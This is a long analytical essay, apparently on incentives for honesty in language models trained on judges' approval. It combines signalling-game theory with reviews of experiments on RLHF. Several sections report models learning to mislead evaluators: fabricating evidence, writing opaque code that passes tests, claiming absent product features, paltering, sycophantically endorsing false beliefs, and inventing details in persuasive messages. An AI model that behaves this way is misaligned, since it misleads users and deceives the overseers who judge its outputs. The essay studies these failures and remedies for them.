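The same judge can reward honesty or deception, depending on how much it earns from patients. Suppose the hospital trains a model to write the reports. It gains 2 when it stocks correctly, and it also earns a margin $m$ whenever a patient takes the tablet. If patients believe the reports, a true report on a safe tablet is worth $2 + m$ more to the hospital than a false one, and a true report on a harmful tablet is worth $2 - m$ more. The hospital therefore rewards honesty as long as the margin is no more than 2. Above that, it does better when the report calls a harmful tablet safe, even though this misleads its own buyers as well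 as the patients.

One way to tell whether a judge is an audience or a principal is to ask whether the judge would score the output differently if nobody else were going to see it. An audience would give the same score, but a principal would have nothing to score, because it judges the output by its effect on other readers.

By that test, few paid raters are simply audiences. A contractor who compares two answers about a painkiller isn't deciding whether to take it herself. If she picks the answer she would want as the patient, she stands in for an audience, and the argument holds to the extent that she can imagine the patient's position. Meta's annotators, who ranked a character's replies by how engaging they were, were closer to principals because they were judging an effect on the user.

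A principal may want readers to know the truth. For example, a doctor who rates answers by whether patients would choose well after reading them is a principal, and she favors honest answers because her interests match the patients'. But the argument was attractive mainly because it didn't require interests to match, and it loses that advantage when the judge is a principal.

### The same sentence in front of another reader

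Premise 6 can fail even when the judge is competent, well-meaning and reading for herself. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees read 18 research conclusions, including "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Sentences like this, called generics, make a claim about a whole category without specifying how much of it the claim covers. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

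Biomedical researchers rated the generics 0.48 points lower than laypeople, and psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower. So a medical expert who approves the statin sentence may take it to cover fewer people than a patient will. Peters and colleagues suggest that scientists may read more skeptically or rely on background knowledge they share with one another.

Using models as judges could create a gap in the other direction. ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 points higher. DeepSeek's ratings were about a full point above those of the biomedical researchers. Peters and colleagues treat these ratings as patterns in the models' responses and don't claim that the models hold beliefs.

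More cautious wording can widen the gap between expert and lay readers. Each participant saw some conclusions in the past tense, which ties a result more closely to the study that found it. The published regression coefficients imply that the past tense widened the gap between laypeople and psychologists from 0.32 points to 0.81, and between laypeople and biomedical researchers from 0.48 to 0.72, because the experts responded to it more strongly than the laypeople did. An expert judge who asks for the past tense may therefore change her own reading more than the patient's.

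Half a point on a five-point scale is a modest difference, and the study didn't test whether it led anyone to make a worse decision. Peters and colleagues say their measures didn't fully separate how broad a sentence sounds from how far people believe the finding extends. But the experiment shows that judges and readers can interpret the same words differently.

Judges may do better when they can compare wordings. Participants also saw four ways to report that a treatment worked. Only 6% of the humans thought the unqualified generic statement was best, while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time.

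#### Readers with more to lose

A reader can understand every word of an answer as the judge does and still need more assurance before acting on it. Suppose the judge would gain 1 from taking a safe tablet and lose 3 from taking a harmful one. She should take it if the chance that it is safe is above 75%. A patient with a history of stomach ulcers would gain the same 1 but lose 10, so the patient should take it only if that chance is above about 91%.

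The answer "This is safe for most people like you" is true whether the tablet is 80% or 95% likely to be safe. The judge would take it in either case, so she has no reason to prefer an answer that gives the figure. The patient should refuse at 80% and accept at 95%, but she can't tell from the answer which applies. If she reads the answer as permission, as the judge safely could, it misleads her even though it is true.

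Farrell and Gibbons call a game "incoherent" when two receivers with the same information would act as if different states were true, because they weigh the two kinds of error differently. The tablet game is incoherent whenever the chance of safety is between 75% and 91%.

Under incoherence, a speaker can do better by being vague. In Farrell and Gibbons's example, a boss knows which of two candidates will get a promotion and wants both to stay with the firm. If each would stay for a reasonable chance of promotion, the boss keeps both by revealing nothing and loses one by telling the truth. Similarly, a model rewarded by two groups of readers could do well by giving an answer that each group thinks supports what it already prefers.

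In the two-state model, this reward for vagueness disappears when only one audience counts, because the sender then loses nothing by being believed. But the vague answer about the tablet can persist at $\alpha = 1$, because it doesn't hurt the judge, so she has no reason to penalize it.

### Models that are not rational players

The sender in Farrell and Gibbons's model works out what each receiver will believe, then chooses the message that best serves its own interests. A language model may not do this, so applying a theory of rational senders to it needs a justification.

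Biologists faced a similar question about animals and answered that selection can take the place of calculation. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) defines a signal as an act or structure that affects other organisms' behavior, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response to it also evolved. A dog's bared teeth were at first just a sign that it was about to bite. Animals that noticed could retreat or threaten in return, and because of these responses, baring the teeth evolved into a threat display, which a dog can use without understanding why it works.

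The functional reply to the objection is that training, like selection acting on signals, makes outputs more common when judges' responses to them raise the reward. The comparison also applies to outputs that cost nothing to produce. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* concludes that honest signals can be evolutionarily stable even when they cost nothing.

Some researchers who study deception in AI define it the same way. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional account from research on animal behavior, because researchers haven't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. In *AI Deception* (2025), a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, an output is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the signaler's own and the receiver then acts on that belief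 in a way that benefits the signaler.

That last condition matters when readers' reactions don't affect the model's reward. If a false answer persuades the raters and later reaches a patient, the model gains nothing from her decision. So under the survey's definition, the answer may have deceived the raters but hardly the patient, although she is just as badly informed. Defining honesty by what the reader can learn from the answer avoids this problem.

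#### Learning programs in the sender's place

The functional reply can also be tested more directly, by letting simple learning programs play a cheap-talk game. Economists have done this with Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver's action to exceed the receiver's own best action by an amount $b$, called the bias.

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two programs, a sender and a receiver, learn by trial and error. Each program kept a table of how well its past choices had worked and gradually favored the better ones, without reasoning about the other program. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Most simulations ended in an equilibrium, and the messages carried less information when the bias was larger.

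In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), only the sender learned by trial and error. The receiver knew the sender's current messaging rule and responded optimally. When their interests matched, every stable outcome in the baseline case achieved at least 98% of the possible gain from full honesty, and the sender could learn to reach that level even if its messages initially meant nothing. Outcomes fell short of the full gain because the sender kept experimenting, so the receiver could never fully trust a message.

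When the sender's and receiver's interests differed, learning never settled. Over much of the range, the sender kept inflating its messages and the receiver kept adjusting to the inflation. In the simulations, this left both better off than they would have been in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model.

That result qualifies a claim in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). In Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, the sender can only report which of $N$ intervals contains the state, and $N$ must satisfy $2bN(N-1) < 1$, where $b$ is the sender's bias. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two intervals, so the sender can say little more than "low" or "high". The paper says no architecture can exceed this limit, but the limit applies to equilibria, and the sender in Calvano and colleagues' simulations never reached an equilibrium.

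When interests conflict, then, what a learner does depends on how it and its receiver learn. The theory is a better guide when they share interests. Under premises 2 and 3, the model and its judges do share interests, because judges who want the truth reward it. Even then, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out, a training run can settle on the pooling equilibrium. A language model faces less of that risk than these programs, since it starts with words that judges already understand. But the programs were also far simpler than a language model, and Condorelli and Furlan's main simulations had only six states.

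#### Where receivers don't adapt

The analogy with animals is weakest on the receiver's side. Smit argues that signaling is stable only if it benefits both sender and receiver, because otherwise selection favors receivers that respond differently. In a mathematical model from *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, plants that falsely signaled an attack could gain by harming their local competitors. But selection then favored plants that ignored the signals, so the false alarms didn't last. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* calls this kind of reaction "sales resistance".

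A reward model keeps applying the preferences it learned from the contractors even as the language model's answers change. If a false claim scores well, it can go on scoring well until the developers notice or collect new ratings. Patients may learn to distrust the answers, but their distrust doesn't correct the model if their reactions aren't used in training. Dishonest signals therefore may not die out in training, even though they tend to in nature.

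### Readers as eavesdroppers

Hornbills respond to monkeys' alarm calls for crowned eagles, which hunt both species, but ignore the monkeys' calls for leopards, which seldom threaten hornbills. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023) defines eavesdropping as the use of a signal by a third party who is not its intended recipient. *Be loved, be prey, be eaten* explains that "intended" in this field refers to the selection that shaped a signal, not to anybody's intentions.

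Turner and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that eavesdroppers have no effect on the caller, which is premise 5 in another setting. The monkeys' calls evolved among monkeys, but a hornbill can still learn from them that an eagle is near.

An eavesdropper's benefit depends on which errors the caller makes. A monkey that calls at the slightest movement gives many false alarms, while one that waits for certainty misses eagles. The caller's best compromise depends on how much each kind of error harms it. Turner and colleagues found that eavesdropping is most beneficial when both species face similar danger from the same predators, and that this matters more than the caller's overall accuracy. A caller in great danger makes more errors in total, but most are the kind that does less harm to an eavesdropper in equal danger.

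The same can happen with raters. Suppose one panel's judgments lead to 4 wrong answers in 100, all of them missed dangers. Another panel's lead to 10, of which 9 are needless warnings and 1 is a missed danger. If a missed danger does the patient with ulcers 10 units of harm and a needless warning does her 1, the more accurate panel's errors do her 40 units of harm and the less accurate panel's do her 19, so she is better served by judges who have as much to lose as she does.

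The comparison fails when the eavesdropper's reaction benefits the caller. Pied babblers heed the alarm calls of drongos, another African bird, which helps them avoid predators. But drongos also give false alarms to steal the babblers' food. Including users' clicks in the reward creates a similar incentive to deceive, because a false answer can then earn reward through the reader's reaction.

Eavesdroppers can also change a signal by making it dangerous to send. In Hawaii, a deadly parasitic fly finds male Pacific field crickets by their song. In *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal* (2021), Tinghitella, Broder and colleagues studied a new purring song that has spread across the islands. Female crickets responded to it in field tests and the flies didn't, so it may let crickets communicate privately.

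Readers of a model's outputs can have a similar slow influence. Users who complain or cancel their subscriptions may lead a company to train its next model differently, even if their reactions didn't affect the current one's training. Premise 5 is therefore more likely to hold for a single training run than for a series of models. It fits third parties best. For example, a tenant who receives a letter that a model wrote for her landlord can't rate the letter and has no subscription to cancel.

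## Judges who approve what they cannot check

Suppose the contractor who compares two answers about a painkiller doesn't know whether it is safe with a blood thinner and has no time to look it up, but can tell which answer sounds more certain. If she approves that answer whether or not it is true, the second of the six premises fails, and training on her approval won't favor true answers over false ones.

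### Approval that ignores the truth

Let $s_1$ be the state in which a model's answer is right and $s_2$ the state in which it is wrong. The model can present the answer as right or admit that it is wrong. The judge can't tell the states apart, so in both states she gives 1 to the claim that the answer is right and 0 to the admission.

In $s_1$ the truth scores 1 and the false message scores 0, so $v_1 = 1$. In $s_2$ the truth scores 0 and the false message scores 1, so $v_2 = -1$. One of the two conditions for honesty fails, so no separating equilibrium exists. The adviser who earned a commission whenever the patient took the tablet had the same payoffs. The contractor may want patients to learn the truth, but her approval has the same effect as the commission.

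Now suppose she checks some answers. She catches a false claim with probability $p$, and when she does, the model gets $-c$ instead of 1. A false claim then scores on average

$$(1-p) - pc = 1 - p(1+c).$$

An admission still scores 0, so honesty scores at least as well on average as a false claim when $p \ge 1/(1+c)$. The judge has to catch at least half of all false claims if $c = 1$, and at least a fifth if $c = 4$. If she only withholds approval ($c = 0$), she has to catch every one.

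Raising the penalty $c$ can't always make up for careless checking, because judges also reject true claims by mistake. If that happens with probability $f$, a true claim scores $1 - f(1+c)$ on average, and the model does better to disown a correct answer when $f > 1/(1+c)$. A judge who catches 60% of false claims and wrongly rejects 25% of true ones can support honesty with $c = 1$ but not with $c = 4$, where a true claim scores $-0.25$ on average.

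With checking, the game is no longer pure cheap talk, because a false claim now carries a larger penalty than a true one. The patient still can't verify the answer she reads, so she benefits only from checks made during the model's training.

### Convincing evaluators without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an often-cited experiment on judges who struggle to check the outputs they evaluate. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Both tasks have a known correct result, so the researchers could compare the judges' approval with whether the outputs were correct.

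They tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers with arguments, the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. Programming problems had 34 tests on average, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest. This rule imitated human evaluators, who had written 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

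People then evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
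|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three models. The question-answering models invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing than before, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. The students spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and still made more mistakes.

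The figures suggest that $p$ isn't a fixed property of a judge. In the first row, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before the models' training and 35% afterwards. With a penalty of $c = 1$, the first rate would have been high enough to support honesty, but the second would not. Strictly, though, these evaluators were readers, because their verdicts never fed back into training. The models had learned to satisfy an automatic judge, and what they learned also worked on people.

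#### A dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions were not given the passage. Their only input was a question, two answers and an argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

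The code cut the passage to 482 tokens, so the model in training didn't get much of it either. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the setup that used Chatbot Arena votes by switching to a newer model, having it reason before answering, and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

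In a further run, they removed the full passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't be the only reason accuracy fell in the original experiment. The older model or its prompting must have contributed.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They didn't retrain the programming model, but they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment measured it under realistic conditions.

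The original researchers reply in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article.

Both sets of results fit the checking threshold. A reward model without the passage can hardly ever catch a false claim, so training on its approval favors persuasive arguments. When it has the passage, it can catch some false claims, and training favors correct answers. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about judges who lack the facts, but it can't show how often the judges of commercial models lack them.

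### Indifference to the truth

The question-answering models usually lacked the information they needed. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that either had the relevant facts or had evidence that they were missing. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for its truth.

The assistant helped shoppers in a simulated market. It saw a table of each product's features, while the shopper saw only prices and asked for a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The researchers varied the table's entry for the cheapest of three products, so that the requested feature was present, absent or unlisted. They compared a small Llama model before and after it trained on satisfaction ratings. Another model played the shopper and gave each rating straight after the conversation.

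| What the table shows | Assistant claims the feature before training | Assistant claims the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unlisted | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

We can work out from this table how much a shopper could learn from the assistant. The three conditions were equally common, so before asking, she would think there was a one-in-three chance that the product had the feature. Before training, the assistant's claim that it did would have raised that chance to 73%. After training, the same claim would raise it only to 39%. By then the assistant was close to a pooling equilibrium. Its denials were still informative, since the feature was absent in 79% of those cases, but it made them only 11% of the time, down from 27%.

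Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it assigned to a statement being true as its internal belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is $1 - |r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between that probability and what the model claimed. The index is near 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs and near 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

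The index rose by about 0.29 after training. The researchers conclude that the model had mostly retained the facts but had become less committed to reporting them. The model's "belief" is only its response to a different kind of question, but that is enough to show that the information was still available. Meanwhile, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating.

Some of the harm came from true sentences. The researchers use the term "paltering" for misleading with selected facts, as when an assistant praises a fund's past returns and leaves out the risks. They scored the shopper's outcome from −1, for a product without the feature she needed, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. Paltering lowered that score by an estimated 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. A judge who checked each sentence separately would have found nothing to reject, so she can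 be much less likely to catch a misleading answer than a false sentence.

### Training to win customers and voters

In these experiments, the judge was supposed to stand in for a reader. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), simulated readers did the judging. Models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people, chose between them. The simulated readers saw the messages but not the source, so they could not check a claim against it.

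The simplest form of training kept the message most of the audience preferred and taught the model to write more like it. A second form also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The instructions told the models to stay truthful throughout. GPT-4o then compared new messages with their sources and flagged false claims.

| Messages flagged for false claims | Before | After training on choices | After training on choices and comments |
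|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The largest change reported in the paper's abstract, 188.6% more disinformation, is the rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's social media posts. In one of those posts, a death toll of at least 78 became 80. A sales pitch included a "silicone" watch case, though the product's description never mentioned that material.

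False claims became more common in five of the six rows, but most messages still passed the check. The link between false claims and winning is also less consistent than the paper's title implies. After training on choices, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, but its pitches beat the untrained model's by only 50.08% to 49.92%. Llama became more popular on social media while its posts became more accurate. An audience that can't check claims can't penalize false ones, but it doesn't necessarily prefer them, so the result depends on whether the falsehoods happen to appeal to it.

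Selection alone can't explain the largest increases. Keeping one of two messages can at most double the share that contain a false claim, but the share of Qwen's social media posts that contain one more than doubled. Perhaps the model learned a more specific style from the winning posts and then invented details to fit it.

El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches. People chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56%), so the persuasive gains carried over from simulated customers to real people. The result doesn't show that people were choosing the false claims, since few of the pitches contained any.

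### How a preference for agreement spreads

Judges who can't check a claim may instead judge it by whether it agrees with what someone already believes. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes a trained model more sycophantic, by which they mean more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

Suppose a prompt states a false belief, and each of the original model's possible answers either agrees with the user or corrects them. Idealized RLHF gives an answer with reward $r$ the weight $e^{\beta r}$. Let $m_1$ be the average weight of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average weight of the correcting ones. Training increases agreement exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. When $\beta$ is small, so that training changes the model only slightly, this condition reduces to agreeing answers having the higher average reward.

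That difference in reward comes from the raters, and specifically from how they choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If $P$ is the probability that they prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, the quantity that matters is

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P} \text{ over all such pairs.}$$

When the raters' choices fit the standard reward model, gentle training increases agreement if $B$ is positive. Whether $B$ is positive is a different question from which kind of answer raters usually prefer.

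Suppose there is one correcting answer and ten equally likely agreeing answers. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins most comparisons, yet $B$ is about $-0.09$, because the strong preference against the tenth answer outweighs the mild preferences for the other nine. Gentle training would therefore reduce agreement very slightly.

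Stronger training reverses this. With $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is about 1.35 and $m_0$ is 1, so a model that originally agreed half the time would now agree 57% of the time. Training removes the bad answer and favors the nine that raters mildly liked. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version could miss this increase in agreement.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement, and picking from more answers increased it further. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced agreement. Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts, which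 is some evidence that the reward models' human raters could recognize common errors.

Raters might favor answers that agree with the user because agreeing seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Because of the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement will increase most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when users click thumbs-up, though they didn't test this.

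Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. In the example with $\beta = 1$, it is about 0.30, which brings agreement back from 57% to 50%. The paper proves that, among all models that agree no more than the original did, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training.

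The penalty requires someone to know that the user's belief is false, which the judge couldn't establish. It can help when raters know the facts but prefer to be agreeable, but it helps less when they don't know the facts. It also leaves the original model's level of agreement in place. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction, though they cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers.

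### How stable raters' judgments are

The discussion so far treats $P$ as something raters bring with them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a method from psychology called choice blindness to test how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

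The participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One person chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the same person praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for "specific and accurate information".

The result shows that an explanation written after the choice is poor evidence that a rater had a reason for making it. It doesn't show that 91% of ratings are worthless, because a training pipeline records the original click, which Wu's swap didn't change. The explanation page also showed only one of the two responses, so participants had to rely on memory. Nine people who reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet.

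In a second experiment, Wu flipped some of the labels in a real set of human preferences and trained reward models on the altered data. Flipping 16% of labels at random halved the average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers in a small model. In a larger model, it took 33%. Reward models are usually tested on how often they rank a pair correctly, and moderate damage barely changed this accuracy. Flipping 10% of labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points in the small model. When half the labels were flipped, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers worked no better than choosing at random, although the scores kept rising.

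Random instability is less dangerous than a consistent bias because it weakens the incentive to be honest without reversing it. If raters prefer a true answer 70% of the time and 30% of their labels flip at random, the true answer still wins 58% of the recorded comparisons, but its lead in reward falls from 0.85 to 0.32. If another part of the reward gives the false answer a bonus of 0.5, perhaps because it is shorter, the true answer would earn the higher total reward only with the original labels.

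Labeling errors do more harm when they are concentrated on difficult comparisons. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels for which a clean reward model scored the two answers closest together, the reward signal nearly disappeared. Flipping the 30% with the largest score differences left the signal largely intact. Raters who can't check a claim are likely to make errors on difficult pairs.

### Better raters, more time or later feedback

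Choosing better judges or giving them more time could in principle prevent these failures, because anything that raises $p$ above $1/(1+c)$ restores honesty in the model. The evidence for these two remedies differs a good deal.

No experiment here compared more and less expert human raters. Wen and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study, whose evaluators were all reasonably skilled. They didn't vary the time limit either. One of their reward models had learned from evaluators with no time limit and still led to more misleading answers. This is weak evidence against giving raters more time, because the reward model wasn't given the passage and so couldn't use what careful evaluators had found there.

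Model judges can read a long document in seconds, but the evidence on their reliability is mixed. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen an answer they had in fact rejected, nine almost always objected. When explicitly pressured to change a choice, the median model did so 91% of the time. The repaired version of Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model judge with the relevant evidence may catch more false claims than a hurried contractor. However, a persuasive answer might also sway it.

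Delayed feedback has the most direct support. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings given right after the advice with ratings given once the shopper knew what she had bought, using the simulated market. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model predicts what the shopper will do and what will follow, and the judge sees this prediction before rating the conversation.

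The example of the patient shows why this could work. She gains 1 from a safe tablet and loses 3 from a harmful one, and the two are equally likely. If the model always reassures her and she believes it, she expects to gain 1, and an immediate rating reflects that expectation. If the model is honest, she expects 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5, so immediate ratings favor constant reassurance. Ratings based on outcomes favor honesty, because constant reassurance actually gives her −1 on average, while honesty still gives her 0.5.

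The paper's general point is that an immediate rating depends on what the judge believes after reading the output, and the output can distort those beliefs. The simulated outcome comes from a prediction that doesn't use the conversation, so although the prediction may be wrong, the model can't raise its score by making its advice more optimistic.

In the market experiment, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but the shopper's real outcomes fell until they were worse than buying nothing. Training with hindsight raised both. When the shopper wanted an 8K television and none was available, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the options qualified, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did. Liang and colleagues found similar gains for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and report that people who used the hindsight-trained assistants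 also got better outcomes and were more satisfied.

In the main experiments, however, the judges were models, and the consequences were simulated from a table that recorded whether a television had an 8K screen. A patient's outcome is harder to simulate and takes longer to appear. If she bleeds months later, she may not connect it with the tablet, and a simulation can include the bleeding only if the model running it has information about that risk. Real outcomes also reveal some errors better than others. A patient who doesn't take a safe tablet because of a false warning never finds out that it was safe, and may rate the model highly because she believes it protected her.

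## Judges who reward an effect on the reader

A judge can know the truth and still reward an answer for its effect on the reader. Suppose the painkiller's manufacturer trains a model to advise patients on their daily dose, and the manufacturer scores each answer by the dose the patient then takes. The manufacturer already knows the facts, so more time or expertise wouldn't change its scores. It is a principal because it judges an output by what the reader does.

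The patient is now the only one who learns from the output, so the game again has one sender and one receiver, with no second audience to keep the model honest toward her. How much she can learn depends on the bias $b$, the distance between the dose the manufacturer wants her to take and the dose that is best for her.

The adviser on commission wanted the patient to take the tablet whatever the truth was, so she learned nothing from him. A manufacturer's interests may be closer to hers. It earns more if she takes more, but an overdose could lead to complaints and lawsuits, so it may want her to take only slightly more than is best for her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a sender can credibly say in a partial conflict like this.

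### Why only an interval is credible

Doses range from 0 to 1, and the best dose for a particular patient is $\omega$, with every value equally likely. If she takes dose $a$, her loss is $(a-\omega)^2$ and the manufacturer's is $(a-\omega-b)^2$, so missing either target by twice as much quadruples the corresponding loss. The model's reward rises as the manufacturer's loss falls.

Honestly reporting the exact best dose isn't stable. Suppose the bias is $b = 0.04$ and the best dose is 0.40, so the manufacturer wants the patient to take 0.44. If patients believed exact figures, the model would score best by reporting 0.44. If patients knew the bias and subtracted 0.04, the best-scoring report would be 0.48. If they then subtracted 0.08, it would rise to 0.52.

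Naming an interval can be stable because the model can then exaggerate only by naming a higher one, which may raise the dose too much. With $b = 0.04$, the most informative equilibrium divides the scale into four intervals.

```
0 0.01    0.18                0.51                          1
||---------|-------------------|----------------------------|
```

The patient hears only which interval contains her best dose, so she takes the midpoint.

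| Interval | Length | Dose she takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

When the best dose is 0.40, naming the true interval leads to a dose of 0.345, which is 0.095 below the manufacturer's target of 0.44. Naming the top interval would lead to a dose of 0.755, which is 0.315 above the target, so the model does better by naming the true interval.

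At a cut-point, the two neighboring messages must be equally good for the manufacturer. At 0.51 its target is 0.55, exactly halfway between 0.345 and 0.755. In general, if the interval below cut-point $t$ has length $\ell$ and the one above has length $\ell'$, their midpoints are $t - \ell/2$ and $t + \ell'/2$. The point halfway between them is $t + (\ell' - \ell)/4$. Setting this equal to the target, $t + b$, gives

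$$\ell' = \ell + 4b.$$

Each interval is therefore $4b$ longer than the one before it, so messages are fairly precise for low doses and vague for high ones. This is because the model gains little by understating the dose but has an incentive to overstate it.

The lengths of $N$ intervals must add up to 1, so the first has length $\ell_1 = (1 - 2bN(N-1))/N$. This has to be positive, and the largest $N$ for which it is positive is

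$$N = \left\lceil -\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + 2/b}\, \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. When $b$ is 0.25 or more, $N$ is 1 and the messages reveal nothing.

| Bias | Largest number of intervals | Cut-points | Fall in the patient's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 84% |
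| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 58% |

The last column compares the patient with one who hears nothing and always takes 0.5. Even a single cut-point removes more than half of her average loss, so a biased sender can still be quite useful.

These exact numbers come from assuming a uniform state and squared losses, but Crawford and Sobel prove under more general assumptions that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which interval the state is in. They also give conditions under which both sides, before the sender sees the state, prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals.

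The manufacturer's bias also hurts the manufacturer. With $b = 0.04$, it loses 0.0148 on average in the four-interval equilibrium. If it could guarantee exact honesty, it would lose only 0.0016, because patients would always take exactly 0.04 less than it wanted.

### Telling language models about a bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had eight language models play this game in *Truthful AI Advisors*, a June 2026 preprint. Each prompt gave the true state to six decimal places, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for one short message to the receiver. They used the four biases in the table above, plus a bias of zero, and three versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one said that accurate and honest communication was important.

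The original plan required 12,000 messages from four models. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and further prompts were added later, bringing the total to 39,569 messages. The receiver was a statistical program, not a person, and was trained on each model's messages to estimate the state.

The table shows how much the messages revealed, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (which twentieth of the range contains the state). It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

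| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Models' messages |
|---|---|---|
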